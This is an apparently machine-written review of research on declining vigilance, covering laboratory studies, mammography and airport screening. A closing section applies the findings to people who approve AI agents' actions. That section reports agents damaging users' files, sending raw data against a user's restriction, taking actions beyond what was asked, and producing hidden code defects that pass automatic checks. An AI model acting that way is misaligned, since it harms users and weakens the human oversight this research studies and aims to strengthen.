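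People may let their minds wander on purpose or be unable to prevent it. *Propensity to intentional and unintentional mind-wandering differs in arousal and executive vigilance tasks* reports both kinds among 30 people who had to stop a counter whenever it appeared. They reported unintentional mind-wandering on 42% of the occasions when the experimenters asked, and intentional mind-wandering on 26%. Resource control theory better explains the unintentional kind, while a decision that the task was not worth the effort would explain the intentional kind. Mind-wandering rose between the first and second quarters of the session and then levelled off, much as detections level off after dropping early in a watch.

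Resource control theory also requires executive control to weaken, but the evidence that this causes the decline is weak. In Luna and colleagues' reanalysis of the task with rows of arrows, changes in people's control correlated at only −0.14 with changes in their detections, which accounts for about 2% of the differences between people. Detections fell most steeply in the one-third of participants whose control worsened most, and the researchers found the same pattern in separate data from 340 people. But detections also fell in the one-third whose control did not worsen, so Luna and colleagues concluded that something else must contribute and suggested motivation.

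### Harder tasks and brain stimulation

Results with harder tasks have been inconsistent. In a 2004 experiment by Caggiano and Parasuraman, people got worse over time at detecting a spatial signal when they also had to remember locations, but not when they had to remember verbal material. Helton and Russell later found a steeper decline with either kind of memory load. Hemmerich and colleagues cite other studies in which a harder task made the decline steeper, and some in which people did worse on an undemanding task than on two tasks at once.

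Curley, Rhodes and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination*, found that, contrary to their prediction, a remembered standard did not produce a larger decline than a direct comparison of two lines. People made more false alarms when they could compare the lines directly. The experiment closely resembles the one that Curley and Morris modelled, so the two experiments may not be independent evidence.

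Very easy and very hard tasks may both produce a decline while moderately demanding ones do not, which would reconcile the mixed results. This idea fits an earlier experiment with the arrows task, in which detections fell when people had one job or three, but not when they had two.

Hemmerich, Lupiáñez and Martín-Arévalo (2024, *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands*) tried to repeat that result while passing a weak current through the scalp over the right parietal cortex, a region involved in sustained attention. Everyone saw the same displays. With one job, people reported only displaced arrows. With two, they also stopped an occasional countdown, and with three, they also reported which way the middle arrow pointed. Half of the participants received the current for about 28 minutes, and the rest received a sham version that ramped up and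 back down within a minute.

Detections fell about equally with one job and with two, so a moderate load did not protect against the decline this time. The current made no difference in either case. With three jobs, detections fell more steeply, and the current reduced the fall to about the level in the easier versions. This is good evidence that demand can worsen the decline, as depletion theory predicts, but the data for three jobs came from earlier studies, so the researchers did not assign people at random to the easy and hard versions. People with one or two jobs also began by detecting about 95% of signals, compared with 82% for those with three, so the current had less room to improve their performance.

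The stimulated region helps keep the goals of a task active and has connections to brain areas associated with mind-wandering. The current might therefore have strengthened people's control over their attention, so the benefit does not show that the current replenished a depleted resource.

### Breaks

Ariga and Lleras argued in 2011 that brief, rare mental breaks prevent the decline because they let people set aside the task's goal and then return to it. On this view, a watcher needs only an occasional reason to think of something else, not rest. Helton and Russell disputed the claim the next year in *Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused*.

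Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, compared different kinds of break. Students watched small ovals appear beside a cross, 50 a minute, and pressed a key when one was slightly further from the cross than usual. They completed two short blocks, had an interruption of about 106 seconds, then completed another block. In the first experiment, with 266 students, sensitivity (A′) rose from 0.915 to 0.931 in those who rested. It fell by about 0.025 in those who carried on with the task and in those who watched for a letter instead. Switching to a monotonous task with a different goal was therefore no substitute for rest.

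In the second experiment, with 521 students, two more groups did memory tasks during the interruption, one with letters and the other with the positions of dots.

| Activity during the interruption | Change in A′ | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | +0.053 | −12 ms |
| Remembering letters | +0.024 | +4 ms |
| Watching for a letter | +0.004 | +25 ms |
| Remembering positions | −0.011 | +18 ms |
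| Carrying on | −0.043 | +41 ms |

Helton and Russell had predicted that rest would be best and carrying on worst, with letter memory second because it had least in common with watching for a spatial signal. They did not predict the order of the other two. Only two of the 120 possible orders fit this prediction, so the probability of getting one of them by chance is 0.017. But that probability is low partly because it includes an easy prediction, that people do better after a rest than after no break. If rest comes first and carrying on last, only six orders remain, and two of them put letter memory second, so the distinctive part of the prediction had a one in three chance of coming true by luck.

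The benefit of rest is harder for mindlessness theory to explain. During the rest, students had nothing to look at except an occasional message showing the time remaining. If monotony causes the decline, the rest should have helped less than a new task with changing letters. A defender of the theory could answer that the students were free to daydream, so the rest was less monotonous than it looked.

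People recovered quickly, which is awkward for depletion theory. In the second experiment, average A′ fell from 0.900 to 0.865 between the first two blocks, then rose to 0.913 in students who rested. Any resource they had used up in three and a half minutes would have had to return in less than two. However, A′ also rises when cautious people become more willing to report a signal, so some of the recovery may have been a change of criterion.

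### Money

Depletion theory gives no reason to expect a reward to prevent the decline, since paying people does not restore their mental resources. In an earlier study, Esterman, Grosso and colleagues found that rewards raised performance throughout a ten-minute test but left the decline just as steep. This suggested that motivation affects overall performance, while the rate of decline depends on depletion.

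They then noticed another explanation. If people earn or lose a little on every item, less money remains at stake with each minute. Under the opportunity-cost model that Kurzban and colleagues proposed in 2013, people constantly weigh a task against whatever else they could do with their minds, and the feeling of effort is a prompt to switch when something else seems more worthwhile. A shrinking reward should therefore make daydreaming steadily more attractive, even if the watcher's capacity stays the same.

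Esterman and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* by keeping the stakes constant. Pictures of cities and mountains faded into one another every 0.8 seconds, and people had to press a key for cities but not for mountains, which made up a tenth of the pictures. Everyone began with $18. In one version, each wrong press cost 25 cents. In the other, people would lose the whole sum if they pressed for the one mountain with a green outline. They believed it could appear at any time, but it always came after the ten minutes the researchers analysed. The table gives the change in d′ per minute for four groups of 17 or 18 people, each of whom did two sessions.

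| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small losses: −0.08 | Large loss: −0.01 |
| 2 | Large loss: −0.11 | Small losses: −0.07 |
| 3 | No reward: −0.11 | Large loss: 0.00 |
| 4 | Large loss: −0.03 | Large loss: +0.02 |

The threat of a large loss removed the decline in all three groups that faced it in their second session. Practice alone does not explain this, because d′ still fell when people faced small losses in their second session. In the first session, though, d′ clearly declined in one group facing the threat of a large loss and did not reliably decline in another. Esterman and colleagues suggest that a new task makes extra demands on memory, which might deplete some mental resource after all.

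These findings are hard to reconcile with the view that the decline is unavoidable once capacity has run down. Rewards have also worked after much longer sessions, which weakens the objection that ten minutes was too short to exhaust anyone who had already learned the task. In an experiment by Hopstaken and colleagues, described by Esterman and colleagues, both performance and pupil responses recovered when incentives arrived after two hours. But in a study by Reteig and colleagues, an unexpected reward after an hour helped only partly and, according to Hemmerich and colleagues, only briefly.

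A short recovery fits the idea that the brain holds an emergency reserve. Hemmerich and colleagues describe a proposal that support cells in the brain store glycogen, a form of sugar, and release it when a person judges the task worth the extra effort. This would also explain why low blood sugar did not impair sustained attention in some studies. But if people use the reserve only when they judge the task worth it, depletion theory predicts much the same effects of reward as the opportunity-cost model. Researchers would have to measure the reserve itself to distinguish the two theories.

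### Blood flow

Blood flow to the brain falls as detections decline, and Helton and Russell point out that memory tasks use the same frontal regions as sustained attention. But the fall in blood flow doesn't show that depletion causes the decline, because reduced effort would also lower blood flow. A measurement covering a large part of the brain could also miss activity shifting from regions used to watch the display to regions used in daydreaming.

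Brain scans can detect such a shift. In earlier work, Esterman's group found that some errors came when activity was high in the default mode network, a set of regions associated with inward thought. Others came when activity was low in regions that direct attention, and these became more likely later in the task. The researchers called the second kind "depletion" errors, but reduced effort would also lower activity in those regions. A reward could help separate the two explanations. If blood flow and detections both recovered as soon as watchers learned of a bonus, exhausted mental resources could hardly explain the earlier fall.

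### From causes to d′ and the criterion

The theories overlap in what they predict, although depletion is most easily linked to a lower d′, learning how rare signals are to a higher criterion, and disengagement to lapses. Depletion may make every judgement a little noisier, but it may also make a tired watcher skip some items altogether. Hemmerich and colleagues describe overload theories as explaining lapses in this way.

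Drifting attention can also lower d′, both through lapses, which the usual formulas count as poor discrimination, and by making discrimination itself worse. Under resource control theory, a watcher may look at every item while giving part of their capacity to unrelated thoughts. Their impressions would become noisier, just as they would if that capacity had been used up, and the psychometric curve could have the same slope in both cases. But discrimination would recover once the watcher's full attention returned to the task.

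Reduced effort is just as hard to recognize from performance. Watchers who care less may look at the display less often, which appears as lapses, or judge each item less carefully, which lowers d′. They may also stop reporting doubtful signals, which makes their criterion stricter, but learning that signals are rare can have the same effect.

This limits what researchers can conclude about causes from a change in sensitivity. Hemmerich and colleagues inferred from A′ that brain stimulation had improved people's ability to tell signals from non-signals, without making them readier to report. But A′ would also have risen if the current had only kept their minds on the task, because they would have had fewer lapses. The cause is also unclear when model fits show more lapses and no loss of sensitivity. That result counts against a gradual weakening of every judgement, but people could be skipping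 items from either exhaustion or boredom.

An experiment could separate these causes by combining fitted curves with rewards and rest. People would watch until they were detecting fewer signals, and then some would learn of a large bonus while others rested for two minutes. If the bonus immediately stopped people from missing strong signals, they must have been able to attend all along. If the bonus group kept missing strong signals but the rested group did not, the lapses would be much harder to explain without some form of depletion.

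## Does the decline appear in real monitoring work?

People doing real monitoring work raise few false alarms, and in 1977 Harry Jerison doubted that a task altered to produce more of them still posed the same problem. Large records of real work can provide enough false alarms to study without altering the task. At a false-alarm rate of 4%, a million decisions would include about 40,000 false alarms.

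### A million mammograms

One of the largest studies of this kind, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), comes from breast screening in England. It analysed the decisions of 360 experts who read mammograms (breast X-rays) from 1,069,566 women. The experts decided whether to recall each woman for further tests. Recalling a woman with cancer is a hit, and recalling a healthy woman is a false alarm. About one woman in a hundred had cancer detected at screening or within the next three years.

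The screening software recorded the time of every decision, so the researchers could count how many cases an expert had read since the last break of 20 minutes or more. Half of the cases took 36 seconds or less, and most experts needed more than two hours to read 200.

Over those 200 cases, the share of women recalled fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, with much of the drop in the first 40. The average reading time fell from 74 seconds to 55. The share of women in whom the expert found cancer did not change significantly.

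In half of the sessions, two experts had read the same cases in opposite orders, and both recalled fewer women and read faster as they went on. This is good evidence that the pattern did not come from easier cases late in a session, though it covers only the first 60 cases. The fall also remained when the researchers compared sessions of similar length, which they did in case the experts who chose long sessions were the quick ones who recalled few women.

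The paper uses "sensitivity" in the medical sense, to mean the hit rate. If hits stayed level while false alarms fell by a third, the experts must have got better at telling cancers from harmless features, because caution alone lowers both rates. With hits steady at 70%, d′ would have risen from about 2.3 to 2.5.

But a change that is not significant may still be real. In the supplementary tables from Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, the fitted share of women in whom an expert found cancer falls from 0.708% at the second case to 0.643% at the 200th. This is a drop of 9%, with a margin of error from a drop of about 20% to a rise of 3%. One woman in a hundred had cancer, so the hit rate fell from 70% to 64% on these fitted values. If d′ had stayed the same, the fall in false alarms should have come with a fall in the hit rate to 63%, so the fitted values are almost exactly what a stricter criterion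 alone would produce.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues favour this explanation. They adapt a model of visual search in which people have one threshold for reporting a suspicious feature and another for giving up the search. In their version, experts stop looking sooner and require more evidence to recall a woman as a session goes on.

The result also depends on what counts as a break. If any pause of ten minutes counts, the fitted share of cancers found rises slightly, from 0.679% to 0.698%, and d′ rises by about 0.2. We can therefore be fairly confident that the experts became more cautious, but not that their discrimination improved. Lapses cannot explain most of the change, because an expert who stopped attending and recalled nobody would lose hits and false alarms in the same proportion.

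Rest had an effect here too, as it did in Norman Mackworth's experiments, where men returned from a break at full efficiency. After at least eight hours away, experts began by recalling about 5% of women, compared with 4.7% when the researchers also counted sessions that followed shorter breaks. These experts read at least 5,000 cases a year and know that cancer is rare, so they are very unlikely to have been relearning this each morning. Expectancy theory can still explain the pattern if a long run of normal mammograms affects readers' expectations more than their knowledge of the average rate does.

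Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting experts read up to 200 cases without interruption, because a national programme that screens two million women a year could avoid 28,400 unnecessary recalls. That figure compares the recall rate at the 200th case with the rate at the start and assumes that none of the 28,400 women has cancer. Based on the fitted values, about 1,300 of them would have cancer, or one missed cancer for every 21 unnecessary recalls avoided. A second expert would catch some of these cancers, and the true number could be zero. But whether longer sessions are an improvement depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary recall.

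### Norway and the missing misses

A Norwegian study, *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021), did find a clear fall in hits in an analysis of 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists. The radiologists took a median of 35 seconds over the tenth case in a batch and 23 seconds over the 150th. A batch ended when a radiologist paused for at least 15 minutes. A false alarm here means marking a healthy woman's mammogram as suspicious. Radiologists then discuss the mammogram and do not always recall the woman.

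| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England, 2nd case | 70% | 4.0% | 2.28 | 0.61 |
| England, 200th case | 64% | 2.6% | 2.29 | 0.80 |
| Norway, 10th case | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| Norway, 300th case | 82.4% | 3.2% | 2.78 | 0.46 |

The d′ and c values follow from the usual formulas. In both countries the criterion became stricter and d′ hardly changed, so the two studies' results differ less than their conclusions do.

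The levels of the two hit rates are not comparable, because the studies counted missed cancers differently. The English study counted every cancer that appeared within three years as a miss, although some of these had not yet started to grow at the time of screening. The Norwegian study counted a miss only if the other radiologist noticed the cancer, and recorded the case as healthy if both missed it.

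This gap in the Norwegian records can also hide part of a decline in discrimination. The two radiologists normally read the women in the same order, so if both became worse late in a batch, there would be more cancers that both missed, and the records would not count them. If their misses were independent, the true hit rates would be about 87% and 79%, and d′ would have fallen by about 0.1, a small loss over 300 cases.

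Another weakness of the Norwegian records is that cancer was about twice as common in the first three cases of a batch as in those after the 66th, probably because staff moved women to the front of the batch when they had noticed something suspicious. Backmann and colleagues left out the first three cases when they estimated the trend, but they had no readings in reverse order to check the remaining cases against.

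### Reading in opposite orders

The English data came from a randomised trial that aimed to prevent the decline. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, reasoned that if experts get worse during a batch, two who read it in the same order will both be at their worst for the same women. If one of them read the batch backwards, every woman near either end would have at least one fresh reader.

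The trial included 1,194,147 women in 37,688 batches, with a median of 35 women per batch. The two experts found cancer in 0.88% of women when they read a batch in opposite orders and 0.87% when they read it in the same order. They disagreed about equally often under both arrangements. In most centres the second expert could see the first one's decision, but the result was the same in the 16 centres that concealed it.

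This is weak evidence against a decline, because the design could have detected only a very large one. Suppose that each expert misses 30% of cancers at the start of a batch and 40% at the end, and that their misses are independent. The share of cancers that both experts miss would then be 12.3% when they read in the same order and 12.2% when they read in opposite orders. Among the 600,000 women in one half of the trial, reading in opposite orders would find about ten extra cancers. The researchers had planned the trial to detect an increase of one per 2,000 women, or about 300 cancers.

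Each case's position in the batch is more informative. Between the first case and the 40th, the share of women an individual expert recalled fell from 6.4% to 4.6%, while the odds of finding a cancer stayed almost the same (odds ratio 0.99, margin of error 0.93 to 1.05). *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012), an earlier study of seven experts at one English centre, found that they recalled more women in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten.

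### Test sets with many lesions

Steeper declines appear when radiologists read image sets assembled for experiments. In *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014) reanalysed six studies of qualified readers, combining two of them. Between 41% and 76% of the images were abnormal, far more than in screening.

| Images read in a session | Change in hits (percentage points) | Change in correct rejections (percentage points) |
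|---|---|---|
| 27 mammograms | +15 | +8 |
| 50 mammograms | −7 (not significant) | +7 (not significant) |
| 60 bone X-rays | −1 (not significant) | +27 |
| 100 chest X-rays | −8 | +5 (not significant) |
| 100 chest CT scans | −41 | +3 (not significant) |

With the chest X-rays, hits and false alarms both fell, which is the familiar pattern, although the change in false alarms could be chance. In the CT study, radiologists looked for small lumps in the lung, and the share of abnormal scans that they rated as certainly normal rose from 10% in the first 25 cases to 41% in the last 25. Slightly greater caution should mainly have changed the ratings of doubtful scans, so this rise in confident misses suggests lapses of attention or a failed search instead.

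The CT scans were also the only images in the reanalysis that scrolled past at a fixed speed. A reader whose attention wandered could not make up for it by looking longer, just as a man at Mackworth's clock could not look back at a missed jump.

But the studies also differed in the type of image and the difficulty of the cases. Most used only a few case orders, so some of the change could have come from harder cases late in the session. None of the original researchers designed their study to measure a decline. The 41-point fall is large enough to take seriously, but a single experiment with so many other possible causes cannot establish that the fixed speed was responsible.

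### Airport baggage

Screeners at European airports are not allowed to work at the X-ray display for more than 20 minutes at a time. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023), a doctoral thesis from the University of Basel, traces this limit to laboratory research on vigilance rather than evidence from baggage screening.

Nobody knows how many real weapons screeners miss, but airports can estimate the hit rate by having software insert images of fictional threats into 1–4% of the X-rays. Some evidence suggests that spotting these images is related to spotting real threats, although screeners could learn to recognise the artificial ones. Screeners who detected more of the inserted images also did better in nearly 1,200 covert tests at one airport, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the checkpoint.

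Meuter and Lacherez used this system in 2016 to study sessions of up to 30 minutes at an international airport. The hit rate fell by two percentage points, but only when screeners were inspecting more than 5.4 images a minute. This is good evidence of a small decline at work. The system did not record false alarms, so the fall could reflect a stricter criterion, lost sensitivity or lapses of attention.

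Buser and colleagues later let 22 screeners at another airport work for up to an hour and stop whenever they felt tired. Over four months, their sessions averaged about 35 minutes. Hits again fell over time only when the pace was high. The thesis prints one coefficient that implies the reverse, probably because of a missing minus sign. Screeners also decided faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search as a session went on, so at least part of the change was a stricter criterion for flagging a bag.

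Screeners could stop when they were tired, so those still working after 50 minutes were probably the ones who felt fresh. This could hide a decline that would appear if everyone had to work for an hour. The English mammography data have the same limitation, because the experts also chose when to rest.

In a laboratory experiment by the same group that did set the session length, 71 professional screeners inspected X-rays for an hour, half of them without a break. Their discrimination did not decline, and breaks made no difference to performance, although the screeners without breaks reported more distress.

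Each screener did the test twice, once with a threat in one bag out of eight and once with a threat in half of the bags. From the first 20 minutes to the second, screeners became stricter about reporting threats when threats were rarer and more willing to report them when threats were common. This is some of the best evidence for expectancy theory, because tiredness or boredom doesn't explain why the criterion would move in opposite directions. The screeners had been told how common threats would be, but they adjusted only after seeing it for themselves.

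Longer sessions seem to give the same result. In 2007, Ghylin and colleagues tested screeners for four hours and found that hits, false alarms and response times were all lower in the fourth hour than in the first, while A′ did not fall. A′ tends to fall even when people only become stricter, so a substantial loss of discrimination is unlikely.

### Is the decrement a product of the laboratory?

P. A. Hancock argued in 2013 that researchers create the vigilance decrement through the conditions they use to measure it. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues come close to this view when they conclude that a huge laboratory literature led to the wrong prediction about mammography.

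Mammography differs from the laboratory tasks that show a decline, so this criticism of them is too harsh. A mammogram stays on the screen until the expert has decided, so a short lapse delays the decision by a few seconds and doesn't cause a missed cancer. Broadbent's twenty-dial task, which also kept a signal on display, produced no decline either. Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015), at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, drew the same distinction when they asked whether baggage screening is a true vigilance task, since the officer controls the pace, while the signal in a vigilance task usually vanishes. Mammography is also slow, at about two women a minute, and Parasuraman's taxonomy predicts a loss of sensitivity only when events come much faster.

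Self-pacing explains more of the evidence than the other differences between real and laboratory work. It fits the steady discrimination of experts who read at their own speed, the trouble airport screeners have when bags come quickly, and the sharp drop in hits when CT scans scrolled at a fixed rate. But controlling the pace doesn't fully protect performance, because people who can go faster usually do. In Norway, shorter reading times accounted for an estimated 17% of the fall in cancers found.

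Expertise probably helps, but it did not prevent a decline in the qualified radiologists who read the CT scans. In *The Watching*, a review for the MITRE Corporation, Gawron (2019) notes that performance declines much more in newly trained operators than in experienced ones, even though the new operators seem more motivated. Expectancy theory may partly explain this difference, and if so, employers could help beginners by making signals rarer in training.

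High stakes may keep experts trying, and the threat of losing a large sum prevented a decline in some of Esterman and colleagues' experiments. But the baggage screeners in the laboratory kept up their performance for an hour even though there were no real bombs to find. Low stakes alone therefore do not produce a decline, at least among professionals who set their own pace.

Batch length has a less consistent effect. In the reanalysed radiology studies, hits clearly fell only in the two sessions of 100 images. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)*, a study of training for breast screening staff, found that overall accuracy tended to worsen when people read more than 50 scans in a batch. Yet the English experts read 200 mammograms without a clear loss. An MRI scan contains more images than a mammogram, so the number of cases is a poor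 measure of the work done.

Having a second reader can keep a programme's results steady while individual readers decline, because one reader catches some of what the other misses. This cannot explain the main English result, since the researchers analysed only the first reader's decisions. Second reading may still have influenced that result if first readers were more willing to let doubtful cases go because they knew someone else would look.

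Records are much poorer for work that more closely resembles Mackworth's clock, where signals are brief and the watcher cannot control the pace. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues list only two studies of radar operators at work. A brief Royal Air Force report from 1944 found that detections dropped after 30 minutes of searching for submarines and after 45 minutes of searching for aircraft, but it gives few details of the method and omits the number of operators. In 1995 Pigeau and colleagues mixed simulated aircraft into the live traffic that 16 North American air defence operators were watching, and found no decline. Inserting signals lets researchers record what operators miss, but a study of 16 operators could easily have failed to detect a moderate decline.

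## What this implies for watching AI systems over long periods

Vigilance experiments apply directly to a programmer or paid reviewer who spends hours approving an AI agent's requests, because that person judges one item after another, much as Mackworth's men did. An institution or the public may also become more or less alarmed as it hears about AI misbehaviour over the years, but the experiments apply to these groups only by analogy, because their members change and nobody watches continuously.

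### Hours of approving requests

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Many agents ask the user to approve a risky step before taking it. In signal detection terms, a harmful request is a signal. Refusing it is a hit, approving it is a miss, and refusing a harmless request is a false alarm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, also treats monitoring as a signal detection task.

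Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not show carelessness. Users also reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they do not simply approve everything.

The same post describes the most direct test of time on task. Through a research vendor, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work with the agent. During each session the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which 13.6% of testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

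This looks like a steep vigilance decrement, but its cause is uncertain because Anthropic did not publish how often the testers refused safe prompts. Suppose they began by refusing 3% of safe prompts, the rate at which ordinary users refuse prompts of all kinds. If dangerous commands had become harder to tell apart from safe ones and the cutoff had not moved, the testers would still have refused 3% of safe prompts later on. If they had stopped reading most prompts and approved those automatically, the rate would have dropped to about 0.9%. If they had only adopted a stricter criterion, it would have dropped to about 0.5%. One tester answers too few prompts to show the difference, but a thousand testers answering 50 safe prompts each would refuse about 1,500 in the first case, 440 in the second and 250 in the third.

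The testers' poor performance at the start matters more than the later decline. Early in a session, they already approved 83% of the dangerous commands. Attentive reviewers who understood such a command should refuse it nearly every time, so most testers probably were not judging the prompts, did not understand the commands, or saw no reason to refuse because nothing was at stake in the test. Anthropic doesn't report whether it placed the dangerous command at random. If it did not, the people who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start. The company published the result to support replacing manual approval with its own automated check, which is another reason to want an independent replication.

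Users' accounts fit the idea that people stop reading. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners describe becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts, which they blame on time pressure, fatigue and too much information. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Perplexity have named approval fatigue as a core weakness of asking people to confirm each action.

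Human review can fail for reasons other than lost vigilance. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session, so nobody was watching. In 31 cases the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Even a fresh reviewer cannot judge a request to run a setup script if the prompt doesn't show the harmful code inside it.

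### Counting both kinds of error

Some requests look harmless unless the reviewer remembers what came before. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and asks to send the auditor that file. The user allows messages to the auditor and the file name is ordinary, so only someone who remembers the restriction and noticed the copying will see the problem.

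Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays. If a refusal counts as a report, the usual formulas give the following values for the pooled answers.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45% | 8% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16 s |
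| Exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23 s |
| The same details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 68% | 13% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 76% | 14% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33 s |

Reviewers who saw more information refused more unsafe and harmless requests alike, so they had become more willing to refuse. But d′ also rose, meaning they were better at telling the two apart. After adjustment, stating the consequence lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but this advantage is uncertain because the margin of error runs from a drop of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8.

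Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, also counted both kinds of error. In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on every action blocked 60% of the excessive ones and allowed 94% of the required ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.8.

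Another group first set general rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They answered 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but this did not make them more careful. They blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions, mainly because they approved them when asked. Some approvals may have been deliberate. Among those who decided on every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call the user had not requested but might well have welcomed.

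Other studies have counted only hits. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of planted errors.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 programmers check an agent's code in two rounds. Some of the code contained a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. The programmers caught 28% of these defects in the first round. After seeing their results, they caught 51% in the second. Practice could also explain the gain, because everyone saw their results.

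Programmers who missed a defect rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they gave a rating. People who suspected a problem but kept quiet should have been less confident, so a strict criterion is a poor explanation for most of these misses. The programmers more likely found no evidence of a defect. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed a defect and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught one, although the longer time includes fixing it.

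None of these studies tracked both misses and false alarms through a long session. Anthropic measured time on task but published only hits. Hossain et al. and Yan scored both errors, but their sessions lasted about 20 and 11 minutes respectively, and neither reported the effect of time on task. Reviewers probably catch fewer harmful actions as a session goes on, but nobody has shown whether they lose sensitivity, adopt a stricter criterion for flagging, or stop reading.

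### Differences from a laboratory watch

A permission prompt stays on the screen until the user answers, so a short lapse should only delay the answer, as it does for experts reading mammograms. But a user can dismiss a prompt without reading it by pressing the same key as last time. The task then resembles the SART, in which people press for everything except a rare signal. Because harmful requests are rare, a user who approves by habit will usually be right but will miss all the harmful ones.

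The pace is also slow. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took between 16 and 39 seconds, which is at most about four decisions a minute. Parasuraman's taxonomy predicts a loss of sensitivity only above roughly 24 items a minute. But the memory load can be much heavier. Parasuraman's listeners had to remember how loud a tone was, while a reviewer may need to remember an instruction and a dozen earlier steps. Laboratory work gives little guidance on such tasks, so we can't rule out a loss of sensitivity, but the slow pace makes it less likely than the other explanations.

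People who approve requests are often doing something else at the same time. Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, tested 123 people who watched for signals while also doing a tracking task in a driving simulator. Performance declined within about 12 minutes, but the start of the decline varied with the measure and with how fast the items came. A slowdown in one part of a reviewer's work may therefore be weak evidence about the rest.

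Harmful requests are much rarer in ordinary use than in most of these experiments. They made up half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study and seven of the 18 actions in Yan's. Only Anthropic's test, with one dangerous command per session, had signals nearly as rare as those on Mackworth's clock. Experiments in which harmful requests are common probably underestimate how reluctant people become to refuse.

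Users also get little feedback. They may never learn that they approved something harmful, so they can come to believe harmful requests are even rarer than they are. Visible failures may correct this only briefly. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. The effect of Mackworth's telephone call also wore off. However, the comparison of programmers included only 18 people, and programmers did no better overall after a visible failure than before one.

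Supervising an automated system that acts without asking is closer to the clock test, because a dangerous moment can pass while the supervisor's attention is elsewhere. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* (Chong and Baldwin, 2021) reviews evidence from driving automation, including a simulator study by Körber and colleagues in which people watched a car that steered and controlled its own speed. Their pupils gradually shrank, which suggests falling arousal. Their reactions to sounds also tended to slow, and they reported more mind-wandering by the end. Anyone who watches a live feed of an agent's actions, with no prompt to answer, may show the same pattern.

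### Choosing a remedy

An employer who wants to help reviewers should first find out why they miss errors. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose planting known errors in an agent's output and using missed ones to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. The employer would learn more if some planted errors were obvious and others subtle, and if it also recorded refusals of harmless requests. If reviewers miss even obvious errors, their attention has probably lapsed. If they catch the obvious errors but catch fewer subtle ones and also refuse fewer harmless requests, their criterion has become stricter. If they miss more subtle errors while refusing as many harmless requests as before, they have probably lost sensitivity.

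Feedback can also change how people judge rare cases. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, ran a field experiment with 290 people who labelled images of blood cells. Among the images that needed labels, one in five showed a cancerous cell. A third of all images came with feedback, and the researchers varied the share of those that showed cancer. When that share was half instead of a fifth, people missed fewer cancerous cells and raised more false alarms on the images without feedback, as a more lenient criterion should produce.

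| Diagnosis | Remedy | Evidence | Application to AI review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost sensitivity | Slower pace | Parasuraman's listeners lost d′ in the successive task only at the fast rate | Inference |
| Lost sensitivity | Visible standard | Reviewers discriminated better when Hossain and colleagues showed the user's restriction and the earlier steps | Tested in short sessions, but not against a decline over time |
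| Strict criterion | Planted test cases | Reece removed the decline by adding artificial signals | Inference, and Mitchell and colleagues propose it |
| Strict criterion | Feedback | Epping and colleagues reduced misses with feedback on more positive cases | Programmers improved after seeing results, but there was no control group |
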